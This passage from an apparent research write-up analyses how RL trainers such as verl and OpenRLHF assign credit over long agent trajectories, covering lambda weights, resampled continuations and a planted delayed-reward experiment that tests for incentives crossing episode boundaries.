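A published recipe may also override the defaults. OpenRLHF's quick-start command for mathematics removes the critic, moves the KL penalty into the loss with the K2 estimate, and sets β to 0.00001. Someone who knew only the defaults would get the placement wrong and overestimate β by a factor of 1,000. verl's documentation gives two values for the coefficient of a penalty in the reward, 0.005 in the sample configuration and 0.001 in the explanation below it, so a developer who switches that penalty on should set the coefficient explicitly.

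Some setting names and descriptions are misleading. Both verl and OpenRLHF have a setting called "horizon", but it controls how quickly the KL coefficient adapts towards a target. OpenRLHF's setting for the number of episodes counts passes through a batch of prompts, not stretches of interaction whose rewards the trainer adds up. verl describes its "k3+" KL option as giving an unbiased gradient, but the option uses K2's gradient, so it still leaves out divergence at later tokens.

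### A terminal agent with up to 65,536 tokens

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* describes its terminal agents in enough detail to work through the procedure. The agent runs one shell command per turn, for up to 64 turns, in a context of 65,536 tokens. When it submits its work, a hidden script tests the final state of the machine and gives a score from 0 to 1. If the agent makes a formatting error or reaches a limit, it scores 0. The only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ = 1, so the objective horizon is the whole episode.

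The PPO runs use λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the number of tokens the agent generates. With α = 0.5 and the longest conceivable H, 65,536, αH is 32,768 and λ is about 0.99997. The weights on the residuals would add up to about 32,800 tokens over an endless trajectory, and they add up to about 28,300 over 65,536 tokens. The weights halve every 22,700 tokens, and the final residual, which contains the reward, has a weight of e⁻², or 0.14, at the first token.

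The table compares this with other settings. The paper did not test a fixed λ of 0.95 here. The figures in turns assume 64 turns of 1,024 tokens each.

| | λ = 0.95 per token | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 20 | 28,300 | 47,800 | 65,536 |
| Tokens until the weight halves | 13.5 | 22,700 | 68,100 | never |
| Turns until the weight halves | 0.01 | 22 | 67 | never |
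| Final reward's weight at the first token | 10⁻¹⁴⁶⁰ | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1 |

With α = 0.5, the critic's predictions for later tokens carry the remaining 0.86 of the weight at the first token, so most of the credit for an early decision still depends on the critic. The critic had favourable conditions. Its targets were the final rewards, it trained on 250 batches of 64 trajectories before the policy started learning, and its input included the hidden tests and the intended final state. However, only for mathematics does the paper measure how well its critics predict rewards at different positions.

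Real trajectories contain fewer generated tokens than the full context length, because the prompt and command output also take up context. If those filled half of it, the agent would generate about 32,800 tokens, and the weights with α = 0.5 would halve every 11,400 tokens. Whatever the length, the weight at the first token is 0.14 and the weights halve over about 35% of the trajectory. The agents averaged 26 to 30 turns, so 35% of a typical run is about ten turns.

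The runs had no KL penalty. They were asynchronous, so the trainer could be up to four updates ahead of the model that produced a trajectory. The loss left out any token whose probability had fallen below half its original value or risen above five times that value, so these tokens got no credit in that update, whatever their weight. For GRPO, the loss also left out groups in which all 16 attempts got the same score.

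The real-world horizon is short. The paper reports a generation speed of 1,583 tokens per second on each GPU, with 48 trajectories running at once. If each set of 48 shared one GPU, a trajectory grew by about 33 tokens per second, including the time spent waiting for commands. Even the longest trajectory would finish in a little over half an hour. The score depends on the state of the machine at submission, so later use of the work affects the score only to the extent that the hidden tests reflect it.

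### Sampling many continuations

The weights show what the trainer would do with a reward, but not which choices changed the outcome. Sampled continuations, which Wang and colleagues used to test critics, can identify those choices. The success rate of continuations from just after a token, minus the rate from just before it, estimates the token's true advantage. *VinePPO* (2024), by Kazemnejad and colleagues, used estimates like these during training in place of a critic's predictions.

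*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to whole sentences of a model's reasoning. The measured effect of a sentence depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the model's next sentence sets up a problem in one way 80% of the time, though the wording varies, and 70% of those responses succeed. The other 20% of the time, it sets the problem up differently, and only 20% succeed. The value before the sentence is 0.6, so a sentence of the first kind has an advantage of only +0.1. But replacing it with one that differs in meaning, a comparison that *Thought Anchors* also makes, would lower the success rate by 50 percentage points. The advantage is the figure to compare with the trainer's credit, but the 50-point drop better shows how much the answer depends on the sentence.

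These estimates are noisy. The standard error of a success rate p from n continuations is √(p(1−p)/n). With 32 continuations, it is 8.8 percentage points when p is 50% and 5.3 when p is 10%. An effect is the difference between two such rates, which makes its error about 1.4 times as large. For success rates near 50%:

| Continuations from each position | Standard error of one rate (points) | Standard error of a difference (points) | Change equal to two standard errors |
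|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 128 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2 |

32 continuations are enough to identify a decisive mistake but not an ordinary useful step. If none of the 32 succeeds, the formula gives an error of zero, yet the true success rate could be as high as 9%. A search for the most important step can also pick out one that has no effect, because among 50 such steps the largest measured rise would typically be more than 25 percentage points. Any step that stands out therefore needs a second estimate from fresh continuations.

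Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. To check critics on about 5,100 responses, Wang and colleagues sampled roughly 5.9 million continuations. For an agent, sampling 32 continuations from each of 50 steps in a single trajectory takes about as much compute as running 800 full episodes. The experimenter also has to restore the files, running programs and anything else the agent had changed by each step. Within a single response, nothing needs restoring because the text so far is the complete state.

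The same continuations can also be used to measure how much credit the trainer delivers. An experimenter samples continuations after each of two alternative tokens at one position, runs the trainer's advantage code on all of them without normalization, and averages the advantage each token receives. Any error in the critic's prediction before the token cancels in the difference between the two averages, because both share it. If the sampled success rates differ by 0.4 and the average advantages differ by 0.1, a quarter of the token's effect reaches its gradient. Repeating this at different distances from the end shows how far credit reaches in the whole system, including any contribution from the critic.

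Checking only whether advantages have the right sign is much less informative when λ = 1. The advantage is then R − V(s), which is positive throughout a correct response and negative throughout a wrong one as long as the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues report that their critic's sign accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary critic's. Unlike an ordinary critic, theirs can't predict values outside that range, so part of the gain may come from the limit rather than from better credit for individual steps.

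### Planting a delayed reward

A more direct test is to reward an otherwise unimportant choice after a known delay and see whether training changes what the model chooses.

Suppose a coding agent calls its first scratch file "notes" about half the time and "log" otherwise. If the agent chooses "notes", the experimenter adds 0.2 to the reward d steps later. Separate copies of the model train with d = 1, 10, 25 and 50, because a habit learned with a short delay would persist in a test of a longer one. A control copy gets equally frequent bonuses at random. If the main score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 0.2 difference equals two standard errors after about 50 episodes with each file name.

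The effect of delay on learning depends on the algorithm. Under GRPO with one score per episode, the model should learn the choice equally fast at every delay, because the bonus adds the same amount to that score whenever it arrives. With full returns and a discount of 0.9 per step, the push towards "notes" should be 35% of its undiscounted strength at a delay of 10 steps and 0.5% at 50.

With λ = 0.95 per token, the result depends on the critic. Because the file name stays in the context, the critic may learn to predict the bonus as soon as the agent makes the choice, which would make the credit arrive early. A critic that always predicts the same value can't do this, so in a second run with such a critic, the effect should disappear beyond the first hundred tokens or so. The difference between the runs shows how much of the credit depends on the critic.

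To test the episode boundary, the experimenter pays the bonus at the start of the next episode, which begins with the same files. An ordinary policy gradient should not make "notes" more common. If "notes" does become more common, something connects the two episodes. The trainer may be adding their rewards together, the critic's prediction may be replacing the rewards after the boundary, or an outer loop may be selecting among copies, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

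"Notes" could also become less common. If both episodes belong to the same GRPO group of 16, the bonus in the second raises the group's mean by 0.0125. This lowers the first episode's advantage by the same amount before normalization, so training slightly penalizes the choice that earned the bonus. The usual proof that subtracting a group's mean doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient assumes independent attempts, but here the first episode affects the second's reward.

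If the choice doesn't change, the first thing to check is the run with d = 1. If that shows no change either, the test was too weak to detect anything. The agent must also have tried both options often enough, since training can't reinforce a choice that never occurs. Even then, the test may miss an effect. With 500 test episodes from the trained copy and 500 from the control, the difference in how often they choose "notes" has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a true effect of 6 points could still give a measured difference of zero. Weak credit may also need longer training, because a weight of 0.14 reinforces a choice about a seventh as strongly as a weight of 1.

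A null result beyond the boundary is evidence only about the pressure this training run put on this choice. It can't rule out a longer-range aim from pretraining, because a file name would give the model no reason to act on such an aim. It also can't rule out pressure from the decision about which version to release.
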